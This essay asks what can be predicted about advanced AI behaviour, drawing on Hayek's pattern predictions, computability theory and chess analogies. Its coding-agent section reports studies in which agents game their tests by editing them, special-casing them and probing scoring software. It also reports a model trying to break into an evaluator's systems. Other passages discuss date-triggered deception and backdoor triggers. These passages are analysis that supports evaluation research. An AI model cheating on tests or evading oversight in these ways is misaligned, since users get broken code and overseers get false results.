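# What Can Be Predicted About the Behaviour of Advanced AI, and What Cannot

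## What is the difference between predicting an act and predicting a pattern?

The predictability of an AI system concerns which statements about its future behaviour people can reliably make. A forecaster might predict a particular act, such as the exact text the system will produce in response to a given request, or only a pattern, such as how often it will make a certain mistake or what it will never do. Economists and ecologists faced versions of this problem long before anyone built a modern AI system. The problem matters in practice now because calling a system aligned means predicting what it will do in situations nobody has observed yet. A system is aligned, roughly, when it reliably acts as the people responsible for it intend.

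### Models, agents and tests

Most current AI systems are built around a large language model, a program that produces text in pieces called tokens, each a word or a fragment of one. The program is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, and each connection has a numerical strength called its weight. Large networks have hundreds of billions of weights, and nobody sets them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how training sets them. In pre-training, developers feed the model an enormous body of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with further examples of the behaviour they want or by reinforcement learning,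 in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever earned a reward. Unlike an ordinary program, where an engineer can point to the line that rejects a wrong password, the trained network is a very long list of numbers, with no line that someone wrote to produce a particular behaviour.

Asked the same question twice, a model will often give two different answers. At each step the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the surrounding software draws one of them by chance, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likelier tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the likeliest one, so identical requests ought to get identical answers. They often don't. As tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) recounts, the company Thinking Machines Lab sent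 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero to the model Qwen3-235B and got 80 different answers, which first diverged around the 103rd token. The cause was mundane. A server handles requests in batches, the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds up its numbers, and because computers round as they go, a different order can give a very slightly different sum. Occasionally that is enough to change which token comes out on top. When the engineers fixed the order of the additions regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers agreed to the last bit. So the variation comes from how people run the model, and they can remove it. (Someone who keeps a record of the random draws can replay answers at higher temperatures as well.)

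An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a file editor or a web browser, so that it can act on the results of its own earlier steps. A coding agent reads files, changes some of them, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again. Small differences can grow over these steps, because one different token early on may lead the agent to open a different file and act differently from then on.

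Before release, developers test a model on prepared tasks and record what it does. Deployment is the use of the model by real users or on real tasks. Distribution shift is any difference between the situations in which a system was trained or tested and those it later encounters. For example, a coding agent tested only on small, tidy projects encounters such a shift when a company uses it on twenty-year-old payroll software. A common consequence, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap", is that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards.

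### Hayek and Weaver

A specific prediction states the particular act or output that a system will produce in a particular situation. A pattern prediction states general features of the system's behaviour (its kind, form, direction of change or limits) and leaves the particular acts open. The economist Friedrich Hayek drew this distinction in his Nobel lecture of December 1974, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (Hayek, 1974). He argued that economists had copied the methods of physics and so trusted whatever they could measure, in particular the correlation between total demand and total employment. His own explanation of unemployment was a mismatch between where demand falls and where workers are, which he admitted he could not quantify. He thought an economist may know the general conditions under which a market settles but never the particular prices at which it will do so, since those depend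 on facts scattered among millions of people. The economist can therefore predict only the pattern.

Hayek's example was a ball game between a few players of about equal skill. An observer who knew the state of each player's attention, perceptions, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment could probably predict the result. Nobody can find those things out, so nobody can scientifically predict who will win. But a spectator who knows the rules of various games will soon recognise which one is being played, and can then tell which kinds of action to expect and which not to.

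Hayek had worked out the idea ten years earlier in an essay, *The theory of complex phenomena*, using algebra as the model. An equation with its values left blank defines a class of patterns, and filling in the values gives a particular case. For instance, x² + y² = R² describes every circle around a given centre. Without a value for R, it doesn't specify the circle's size, but it excludes every square. Hayek thought Darwin's theory of natural selection was probably the best example of a valuable theory whose details nobody will ever fill in.

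He insisted that observation can refute a pattern prediction. If the spectator has announced a game of football and the outfield players start carrying the ball around in their hands, the spectator was wrong. Without that condition the idea would be an excuse for vagueness. It does sit awkwardly with the philosopher Karl Popper's preference for theories that a handful of measurements could overturn, because a theory that permits many outcomes is harder to catch out. The introduction to a reprint of the 1964 essay offers a partial way round this. Chaos theory gives up on the long-run path of an erratic system, but it can predict where ordered behaviour turns into disordered behaviour, and that boundary is a number which an experimenter can check. A good pattern prediction can often yield something that sharp. (Hayek's diagnosis of unemployment, and the case against economic planning that he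 built on the same ideas, are much more contentious than the distinction, which doesn't depend on them.)

Hayek took his explanation of why detail can be predicted in some fields and not in others from Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation. Weaver (1948), in *Science and Complexity*, began with a billiard table. Classical mechanics can handle one ball easily and two or three with effort, but ten or fifteen take too much work to be practical. With millions of balls the problem gets easier again, because we can use statistics to answer useful questions, such as how many balls hit a stretch of rail per second or how far a ball travels on average between collisions. Similarly, a life insurer can predict roughly how many customers will die without knowing when any one of them will. This is unorganised complexity (Weaver's own word was "disorganized"), and averages suffice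 for it only while the balls move irregularly. If someone lines the balls up parallel to one rail and sends them all off at right angles to the row, they never collide with each other, and the averages are useless.

In organised complexity, the connections between the parts matter as well as the number and kind of parts. Weaver mentioned two substances whose molecules contain the same atoms but are mirror images of each other. One is a poison and the other is harmless, a difference that counting atoms would not reveal. Hayek concluded that statistics about the elements of such systems cannot replace knowledge of each element, and that anyone who lacks that knowledge can predict only patterns. Weaver was more hopeful. He thought science had to learn to handle organised complexity within fifty years, and he expected much from electronic computers and research teams from many disciplines.

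A neural network is organised in Weaver's sense. Shuffling its weights at random within each layer leaves every average the same, but the network will then produce gibberish. However, if thousands of unconnected users send one network ordinary requests, a tester can estimate how often its *runs* go wrong without understanding any single case, much as an insurer estimates deaths. An economist can't do this, because nobody can rerun the 1970s a thousand times. The tester's estimate still depends on Weaver's condition that the cases vary haphazardly, and two things can break it. A user may reword a forbidden request until one version works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, in which case test runs may differ systematically from real ones.

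### What is missing when every weight is on file

Hayek wrote mostly as if the obstacle to precise prediction were a shortage of facts. Scheall (2015), in *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, separates two obstacles. The data problem is that nobody can gather all the facts a theory needs. The theory problem is that the theory has gaps, so it would not give a precise answer even with all the facts. It may, for example, omit a relevant variable or leave out how the variables affect one another. Scheall ranks predictions on a scale from 0, for a statement that excludes no possible event, to 1, for a statement that excludes all but one. A complete theory with no data gives a pattern prediction somewhere in between, and an incomplete theory gives only part of a pattern. Scheall also argues that no general argument can settle whether a complete theory with no data excludes more than a partial theory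 with all of its data.

For a trained network, the kinds of facts that Hayek's economist could never collect are all available. The developer has every weight on file, and engineers can record every intermediate number in a calculation and repeat a run exactly. The network's own arithmetic is even a complete theory of a kind, because it turns an exact input into exact probabilities for the next token. Anyone with the weights, the input and the random draws can therefore find out exactly what the model will do by running it.

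Researchers still lack two things, the future inputs and a usable theory. The inputs include what users will type, what an agent will find in the files it opens, and what a website will send back. Lacking them is a data problem, but the missing data lie outside the network. A usable theory is missing because the arithmetic deals with one input at a time, whereas a claim about alignment covers inputs that nobody has listed. People would like a way to derive from the weights a short rule such as "this agent falsifies tests when it has failed several times and nobody has told it that it may give up". Scheall's theory problem therefore appears here in a slightly unusual form, because the detailed theory is complete but the general one barely exists. In the 1964 essay, Hayek used computers to make a related point, that an observer will not learn much from statistics about a population of computers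 without access to the code they run. With neural networks, researchers may have the code, but it consists of billions of numbers and is difficult to read.

Only some of these gaps are limits in principle. One is that no study of a network can reveal what a stranger will type into it next spring, although a company can narrow that gap by allowing the agent only one narrow kind of job. The lack of a usable theory is a limit of present knowledge. There may be no such theory to find for networks of this size, but slow progress so far doesn't show that. Networks may also be computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find the exact outcome with less work than running the process. That would be another limit in principle, but only on predicting exact outcomes.

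### Five predictions about one coding agent

Suppose a company gives a coding agent a faulty program and a set of unit tests (small checks that the program returns the right answers). The agent is supposed to repair the program, but it might instead fake the result, so that the tests pass and the fault remains. Here are five predictions someone could make about the agent, with what would refute each.

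| Prediction | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact output | Given this project, this request and these settings, the agent will delete line 14 of the test file | One run under the same conditions with any other result |
| Frequency | The agent will falsify the result in 10% of tasks of this kind | A large sample of such tasks with a rate clearly above or below 10% |
| Direction of change | The agent will falsify results less often if its instructions tell it to stop and report faulty tests | A comparison over many runs in which the rate stays level or rises |
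| Acts ruled out | The agent will never alter the copy of the tests that decides its score | One altered copy |
| Qualitative form | When the agent falsifies a result, it will mostly do so by editing the tests | A set of falsified results in which most involve some other trick |

Only the top row is a prediction of a specific act. A predicted frequency, like the other pattern predictions, doesn't specify what the AI will do in any particular case, but it commits the forecaster to a number.

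In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often AI agents cheat on programming tasks. They altered the tests in two existing collections of tasks so that the tests contradicted the written specification, for instance by changing a correct expected answer of 2 to 3. They told the agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so an honest agent must fail and every pass counts as cheating.

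The frequencies varied widely with the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set, which involved repairs to real software projects, and on 2.9% of another, which involved short self-contained problems, although the researchers had altered the tests in the same way in both. A predicted frequency is therefore of little use unless it comes with a stated range of situations and an agreed definition of the behaviour. *EvilGenie* (2025), a later benchmark for the same kind of cheating, raises the objection that many of the supposed cheats corrected a wrong test, which broke the instructions but is arguably what a user would want. Agents in *EvilGenie* edited tests far less often, even though nobody had forbidden it.

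For newer models on a different kind of task, the figures fall between those two. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the UK government, asked models to find a hidden code in a simulated computer network and counted any step outside the rules as an attempt to cheat. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the rates over 475 runs per model included 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. If the runs are independent, each rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so the data don't clearly show a difference between the two GPT models. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* treats the rates as lower bounds, because the automated monitor that flagged the attempts may have missed some.

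Predictions about the direction of a change held up better than predictions of specific numbers. On the short problems, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% by rewording the instructions, with the strictest version telling the agent to stop and explain any faulty test. On one set of software repairs, strict wording reduced cheating only from 66% to 54%. A prediction that stricter instructions would reduce cheating would have been right both times, but using the size of the effect on one set to predict the other would have been badly wrong. Predictions about direction can also fail. More capable models generally cheated more on the software repairs, but AISI found no clear trend with capability in its own tests, and suggests that the details of how a company trains a model matter more.

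Which acts can be ruled out depends on what somebody has blocked. When Zhong and colleagues made the test files read-only and restored the originals before scoring, agents could no longer pass by editing the tests. They could still write code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer. Hiding the tests altogether brought successful cheating close to zero, but also made honest work worse. AISI describes a more alarming case, in which a misconfigured task was impossible to complete. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt failed because those systems were secure. It might have succeeded against weaker ones, and a list of the tricks that testers expected would not have protected them.

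Cheating took four forms in the programming experiments. Agents edited the tests, wrote code that recognised them, replaced an ordinary number with an object that counts as equal to anything, or kept a tally of calls so they could answer the same question differently the second time. On one set of tasks, edits to the tests made up more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and by Qwen3-Coder, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods fairly often. A forecaster who knows the model can therefore predict the form of cheating quite definitely. But the same list doesn't fully fit AISI's tests, where common methods were to search the internet for solutions, attack machines outside the task and probe the scoring software. The broader prediction that "the agent will find some way round the task" fits both sets of tests, but it would also fit almost any misconduct. Popper's worry about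 vagueness applies here, and the remedy is to write down in advance which forms the prediction excludes. Even then, a determined defender can save the prediction by disputing whether a given case was really cheating. Scheall makes the general point that a theory's supporters can always explain away an awkward observation by adding a special excuse.

A less detailed prediction can be more useful because it can cover more cases. The prediction that an AI will never alter the scored copy of the tests leaves most of its behaviour unspecified, but it applies to every run. A prediction of the AI's exact output, if anyone could make one, would apply to only one run.

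### Three grounds for a guarantee

People who make a claim about alignment also have to give a reason for believing it, and the reason can be of three kinds.

A structural guarantee is a claim that follows from how a system is built, connected or constrained, regardless of what it computes internally. For example, the coding agent cannot alter the tests that decide its score, because they are on a separate machine that it cannot access.

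A statistical guarantee is a claim, inferred from samples, about how often a behaviour occurs over a stated range of situations. For example, if testers draw 1,000 tasks at random and find no falsified results, they can claim with 95% confidence that results are falsified in less than about 0.3% of tasks of that kind.

A mechanistic guarantee is a claim about a system's behaviour derived from an understanding of its internal computation. For example, suppose researchers traced the steps in the network that lead the agent to edit a test, and showed that no input from the company's projects can trigger those steps. They could then claim that the agent will not edit tests in those projects.

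These three differ in whether they require the two missing things, knowledge of future inputs and a general theory of the network. The separate machine requires neither, but it protects only the scored tests, and the agent may still write a program that is wrong in ways the tests don't check. The 0.3% figure requires no theory, but it applies to future tasks only if they resemble the 1,000 that the testers drew, and distribution shift can make them differ without anyone noticing. Only the mechanistic claim requires the general theory, but it could in principle cover inputs that no tester has tried.

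## Does the theory of computation rule out predicting what a network will do?

A mechanistic guarantee would require a general method for working out, from a network's weights, what it will do with untried inputs. Several authors argue that old theorems about computer programs make such a method impossible. The theorems are correct, but they rule out less than these authors tend to suggest.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

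The halting problem is to decide, given any program and any input, whether the program will finish or run forever. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite, so that it loops forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "loops". Either answer would be wrong, so the checker cannot exist. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares the checker to a library catalogue that lists, for every book, whether it will ever have a sequel. The catalogue fails if an author looks up her own book's entry and does the opposite.

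Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to almost any question about what programs do. It covers every property that depends only on a program's behaviour (and not on, say, the length of its code) and that some programs have and others lack. No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property. The proof shows that a checker that could do this would also solve the halting problem. For example, to find out whether a program M ever stops, we could write a second program that runs M in isolation and deletes a file only once M has stopped. A perfect checker for file deletion would then tell us whether M stops. "Never falsifies a test result" is a property of this kind once someone has defined it precisely, so the theorem applies to alignment.

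Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, applies the theory of computation to a gatekeeper who reads each program an AI assistant writes and decides whether it may run. If the rule is that a program must never perform some forbidden act, the gatekeeper can eventually catch any violation by running the program and watching, but no method can clear every safe program. For example, a program might search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and perform the forbidden act if it finds one. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not settled. It passed every test, but the tests ran it for at most a million steps. If the rule is instead that a program must eventually answer every request, or that what it publishes must not depend on a secret, no method can reliably confirm either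 compliance or violation.

These results rule out a single method that is right about every program. They still allow a method that is right about most programs and answers "don't know" about the rest, or a proof about one particular program. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) points out in *Setting the Demons Loose* that scientists may also have many methods, each of which works for a broad class of cases. The programs that defeat such methods tend to be unusual. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the difficulty comes from programs designed to cause it, not from typical ones.

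### From programs to AI

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) cites Rice's theorem and then offers a separate proof that no person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, defined as a system more intelligent than any human. If a person could predict those decisions, they could make the same ones and would be as intelligent as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

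At best, this argument rules out predicting every decision by unaided thought. A weak chess player can find out an engine's next move by running a copy of the engine, without becoming a better player. Predicting only some of the decisions involves no contradiction either, since a beginner can often see that a grandmaster is about to recapture a queen. Yampolskiy allows that statistical prediction can do better than chance, and that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue could predict that it would try to win, so the argument applies only to specific predictions. His conclusion that AI can never be completely safe needs the further premise that safety depends on specific predictions, and often it doesn't. For example, someone who puts the scored tests on a machine that an agent can't reach doesn't need to know what the agent will try.

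The philosopher Marcus Arvan makes a different argument in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), an opinion article for Scientific American. A model might have learned to tell humans the truth, or to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026 and then to lie. Both functions fit all the evidence from before that date, so no earlier test could have told them apart. That date has passed, but the same argument applies to infinitely many later dates. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, states much the same point as a theorem: for any finite set of tests, there is a possible system that behaves well on all of them and disastrously on some untested input.

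This is the problem of induction and has little to do with computation. It applies equally to bridges and vaccines, and engineers can still make predictions because they have reasons to think some hypotheses much less likely than others. With a network, they could also examine the weights, which must contain any rule with a date in it. Someone who could read the weights might therefore distinguish two functions that behave identically in tests. Arvan replies that studies of a network's insides also cover only a tiny fraction of the situations it could meet. That is a fair criticism of existing studies, but it doesn't prove that no study could do better. The article also wrongly calls the number of possible prompts uncountable, when there are only finitely many texts of any given length. The argument is most worrying when a model can recognise a test, because then there is a specific reason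 to suspect that it behaves differently elsewhere.

In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) argue from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem that misalignment is inevitable in sufficiently general AI. Gödel's theorem shows that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. In a preprint of the work, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), they also draw on Gregory Chaitin's results on randomness.

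Undecidability alone can't show that aligned programs are impossible. Rice's theorem applies to alignment only if at least one program is aligned, because otherwise a checker could correctly answer "not aligned" every time. Many systems may be aligned even if nobody can recognise every one. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also ran ten debates on ethical questions, and if anything the results suggest that some behaviour is predictable. Across 1,029 comments, proprietary models kept to a narrow range of views and rarely changed their positions when a human provoked them, while open models shifted often when other models argued with them. Someone could use these results to make a pattern prediction about the next debate.

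*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) also considers chaos, the tendency of small errors to grow exponentially in some systems. It argues that no agent can compute its own forecast horizon, meaning how far ahead it can predict reliably, for every environment. This again rules out only a method that works in all environments. An agent could still estimate its horizon in one environment by comparing its past forecasts with what happened.

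### One pass through a network, and many

Rice's theorem concerns programs that may run for any length of time and use any amount of memory. A single pass through a neural network is a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple steps, so it always finishes. If the input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and a checker could in principle try them all. Melo and colleagues describe the problem as decidable but intractable. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. They mention that a better approach for some networks is to divide the inputs into regions where the network's output varies linearly and check one region at a time, but a large network can have an enormous number of regions too.

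A full answer takes one pass per token, until the model produces an end marker. Nothing in the network guarantees that this will ever happen. In practice the surrounding software cuts the model off after a set number of tokens, so the process is still finite. (Developers sometimes push the other way. One technique for reasoning models suppresses the end marker and adds the word "Wait", which makes the model reason for longer.)

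Agents are different because they can keep taking steps indefinitely, and files and other tools give them memory that can grow. An agent that can write and run code can imitate any program, if nothing limits its time and memory. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to run the Goldbach search and to delete the tests if it ever finds an exception. Even if the agent is perfectly obedient, nobody can currently say whether it will delete the tests. Because a single agent of this kind can imitate every program, the halting problem can affect that one system as well as the class of all programs, and no method can correctly predict what the agent will do on every task it might be given.

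Real computers have finite memory and so a finite number of possible states. That doesn't help much with prediction, because one megabit of memory already has 2^1,000,000 states.

### Can designers avoid the problem?

Melo and colleagues accept Rice's theorem but reply that it concerns arbitrary programs, whereas developers choose which programs to build. They recommend starting from components that provably have the desired property and combining them only by operations that preserve it. They also want every system to stop, which a counter can ensure by ending the run after a fixed number of steps. This makes alignment decidable again, at least in principle. For any system that always stops, they add a judge program that examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. This structure guarantees that every output of the combined system satisfies the judge, whatever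 the network computes.

The counter is easy to build, but in the worst case, checking a program still takes about as much work as running it. Pérez-Acle proves that a time limit makes every rule decidable, but that any checker that is always right must run for essentially the whole limit on some programs. A counter also stops only the agent itself. In one of AISI's tests, a model ran code on an outside internet service, and a counter on the model wouldn't stop such code.

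As an alternative to a counter, Melo and colleagues suggest giving the system a reward that falls over time, until stopping is always the best choice. This reward would guarantee stopping only if the trained system maximised it. But whether a trained system pursues the objective its designers specified is the question the paper set out to answer.

The filter's guarantee depends on the judge's accuracy. For some properties, the judge is easy to write. If a network's output should be a probability, for example, a single line of code can force it to lie between 0 and 1. But nobody knows how to write a program that recognises harm exactly, and the judges that companies use on language models today are themselves trained networks, with no proof that they are accurate. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a system which halts isn't necessarily aligned, and that the same construction could produce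 a provably misaligned one.

Safe parts can also combine into an unsafe system. If two steps each halt, running one after the other also halts, but a combination of harmless parts is often not harmless. For example, it may be safe for an agent to only read confidential files, or to only send emails, but an agent that does both can leak the files. For most of the properties people care about, nobody has found operations that preserve them. Melo and colleagues leave language models to future work.

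Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects to their reply on other grounds. The paper grants that a checker can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe. But a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no checker can decide such questions for all possible finite systems, and the paper argues that a system which rewrites itself needs a guarantee covering all of them. A developer with a fixed system doesn't need that guarantee and only has to check the one system. Self-modification is a more serious difficulty, because each change produces a new system.

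I think Gumbau Mezquita goes too far in concluding that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

A program whose only change is to print a different greeting each day never stops changing, but it is obviously as harmless tomorrow as it is today. The designer needs to allow only changes whose effects are known, which is close to what Melo and colleagues recommended.

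### Wolfram's cellular automata

Even when a question has a computable answer, there may be no quick way to get it. Stephen Wolfram, who introduced the idea of computational irreducibility, illustrated it with cellular automata. One kind starts with a row of black and white cells and adds a new row beneath it, colouring each new cell according to the three cells nearest to it in the row above. Those three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Under Rule 110, a new cell is white if the three cells above it are all white, all black, or black-white-white in that order, and black otherwise.

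Some rules soon produce a uniform or repeating pattern, so anyone can predict row one million without drawing all the rows before it. Others produce patterns that look random, or that mix order with apparent randomness, as Rule 110 does. Wolfram claims that the only way to predict a row of these patterns is to work through every row before it.

Tabatabaei Ghomi notes that Wolfram gave no formal proof of this and didn't define precisely what counts as a step. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can imitate any computer, so the halting problem applies to it. For most of the other rules this is a conjecture. A random appearance isn't enough to establish it, because Rule 90 belongs to Wolfram's random-looking class and yet has a shortcut. Rule 90 turns a cell black when exactly one of the cells to its upper left and upper right is black. A little algebra shows that after 1,024 steps, a cell is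 black if and only if exactly one of the cells 1,024 places to its left and right in the first row was black.

Tabatabaei Ghomi mainly argues that irreducibility, even where it exists, would not make a process unpredictable in any useful sense. The paper compares three algorithms for counting bacteria that start from a single cell and all divide in two each generation. Algorithm A adds one for every new bacterium, which takes 2^n − 1 additions for n generations. Algorithm B doubles the total once per generation, which takes n steps. Algorithm C calculates 2^n by repeated squaring, and its number of steps grows only with the logarithm of n. For 20 generations, A needs 1,048,575 additions, B needs 20 doublings and C needs five multiplications. Someone using B or C can therefore predict A's result long before A finishes.

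If C didn't exist, B would count as irreducible under one formal definition, which compares how the number of steps grows as n increases. But growth rates show only which algorithm is faster when n is large enough. A wasteful version of B, with extra steps in each generation, has the same growth rate but takes longer to reach the answer. For fewer than about ten generations, even A is faster than the wasteful version. Irreducibility in this sense therefore guarantees unpredictability only as the run becomes infinitely long. Tabatabaei Ghomi examines other definitions and finds that they rule out only predictions that must be perfectly precise or cover every case.

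Scientists don't hold predictions to that standard. Weather forecasters, for example, use the Brier score, which measures how far the stated probabilities were from what happened, with zero as the best score. In Tabatabaei Ghomi's example, two forecasters each get six days out of ten right. The one who is always 60% confident scores 0.48, and the one who is always 90% confident scores a worse 0.66. A forecaster could use the same method to score predictions about whether a coding agent will cheat, and irreducibility doesn't prevent a good score.

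An irreducible process can also have features that are easy to predict. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed this by coarse-graining, or merging each group of neighbouring cells into one larger cell. Tabatabaei Ghomi reports that this let them redescribe patterns from Rule 110 as patterns from much simpler rules, such as Rule 0, which turns every cell white.

A reader can check one case of this by hand. Under Rule 110, the sequence white-black-white-black-white never appears after the first row, whatever the first row was. (Only three combinations of cells in the row above produce a white cell. Trying each of them above the first cell of the sequence, and working rightwards, shows that none allows the fifth cell to be white.) If we divide each row into blocks of five cells, and call a block black if it contains that sequence and white otherwise, every block is white from the second row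 onwards. The blocks therefore follow Rule 0, which turns every cell white.

So it is possible to make a certain and permanent prediction about a process that can imitate any computer, but this one is nearly empty because Rule 0 preserves almost nothing of the original pattern. No theorem guarantees that a coarse-grained model will keep the feature someone cares about, such as whether an agent tampers with its tests, but irreducibility is no reason to think it won't. Researchers have to find out for each system and each feature.

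### Would checking take too long?

Another kind of argument is that checking is possible but would take too long. Yao starts from the problem of deciding whether a logical formula is a tautology, meaning that it is true whatever values its variables take. An AI system could take values for a formula's variables as input, then act safely if they make the formula true and unsafely if they don't. This system would be perfectly safe if and only if the formula is a tautology. A fast method for checking safety that works for every system would therefore also be a fast method for recognising tautologies. That would imply P = NP, meaning that whenever a computer can quickly check a proposed solution to a problem, it can also quickly find one. Most computer scientists believe this is false.

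Yao extends the proof to systems that may fail occasionally, but only if the permitted failure rate is below 2^-m, since a formula that isn't a tautology might be false for just one of the 2^m inputs. The proof therefore doesn't support the paper's claim that one failure in a billion, a plausible requirement for dangerous systems, falls within the intractable region. Once m reaches 30, 2^-m is less than one in a billion, so the proof no longer covers that requirement. If m is smaller, there are at most about 537 million inputs, and a computer can try them all. To be 95% confident that a system meets the requirement, a tester needs about three billion random trials without a failure, however large the network is. Those trials take a lot of computation, and the result holds only for situations like those in the trials, but the computation doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the system.

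Some of Yao's other proofs have worse problems. In one, a hidden trigger depends on a secret cryptographic key, and Yao argues that checking the system therefore requires breaking the cryptography. But the trigger fires on about half of all inputs, so twenty random tests would miss it only about once in a million attempts. A trigger that fired on a single secret input would be hard to find, which matters if someone has tampered with a model. Yao also argues that safe networks occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights. But a network that is safe with some margin stays safe when its weights change very slightly, so such networks occupy some volume if any exist.

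The strength of these proofs also depends on what they assume. The theorems of Turing and Rice rest on no unproved assumption, and neither does Pérez-Acle's result about time limits. Yao's tautology proof assumes P ≠ NP, and shows only that the time for the hardest cases grows faster than any polynomial, such as n² or n³. Yao also makes a broader claim, that safety becomes exponentially harder to prove as AI improves. Claims like that usually relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard problem about logical formulas, takes exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The tautology theorem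 still stands because Yao doesn't use the hypothesis, and P versus NP remains open, but the exponential claim has lost its most obvious support.

The same goes for part of Gumbau Mezquita's argument. The paper claims that, for some safety requirements on a fixed finite system, every method of checking takes exponential time if P ≠ PSPACE (PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory). That assumption rules out only polynomial time. Running times between polynomial and exponential, such as 2^√n, remain possible, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis can no longer rule them out.

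All these hardness results concern the worst case. Yao replies that the worst case is the one that matters, because a capable system will search for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. That is a good reason to worry about the worst input, but the proofs also depend on the worst choice of system, one built around a hard logical formula, and developers can build something else. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is more cautious. It argues that general verification quickly becomes hard, but accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions.

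### What is left to predict

The theory of computation limits what can be predicted about a network, but it does not rule out approximate predictions about a chosen property of a particular system. No method can correctly predict the behaviour of every program, some processes may have no shortcut to their exact outcome, and a fast check that works for every possible network is unlikely to exist. But if a coding agent must stop after 200 steps, every run ends, and a tester with a clear definition of cheating can see whether the agent cheated. The tester can then estimate how often it cheats on tasks of that kind, without solving the halting problem or finding a shortcut through the network's arithmetic.

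Pérez-Acle points out that even a gatekeeper who needs certainty does not have to classify every program correctly. It needs a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse, and it can treat the programs in between either way. For example, a company might decide to run only programs that finish within a minute and have no network access, and enforce both conditions from outside the program. It would turn away some harmless programs, including a few useful ones, but it would not have to predict what any excluded program would have done.

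## What can be predicted about an agent more capable than its observers?

A gatekeeper can reject every program it can't judge, but a company that wants help with problems its own staff can't solve is in a harder position, because the agent it needs is better at the work than anyone who might check it. In chess, for example, a club player facing the world champion can't predict the champion's next move but can be almost certain that the champion will win.

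### The winner but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, has made much of this argument. He calls the club player's state of mind *Vingean uncertainty*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a superhumanly intelligent character. The editor's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

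Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue, and Yampolskiy makes the same argument about superintelligence. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, attaches two conditions to this argument. The game must be too complicated for perfect play, which rules out noughts and crosses, and the weaker player must work without a machine. Under those conditions, the stronger a program gets, the less sure we are of its next move and the more sure we are of the result. A summary of another Yudkowsky essay, *Expected Creative Surprises*, calls this a "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes".

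*Vingean uncertainty* also describes an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. At each turn the club player writes down a probability for every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The player therefore has the same expectations about either opponent's next move, but should expect to lose to Deep Blue and to have a decent chance against RandomBlue. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the player's probability at each turn falls on moves that look plausible but are blunders. Over 40 turns RandomBlue will blunder twice on average, and it has only about a 13% chance of making no blunders. Deep Blue will recognise and avoid nearly all such moves. A surprising move is therefore probably a mistake if RandomBlue makes it, but probably a strong move that the player missed if Deep Blue does.

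In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is a better chess player than a lesser grandmaster, Mr G. A weak player would guess the same move for both of them in any position, so the belief must be about final positions rather than moves. Someone who holds it assigns more probability to final positions that Kasparov has won, and a vast number of other final positions would refute it. The belief is quite a precise example of what Hayek called a pattern prediction.

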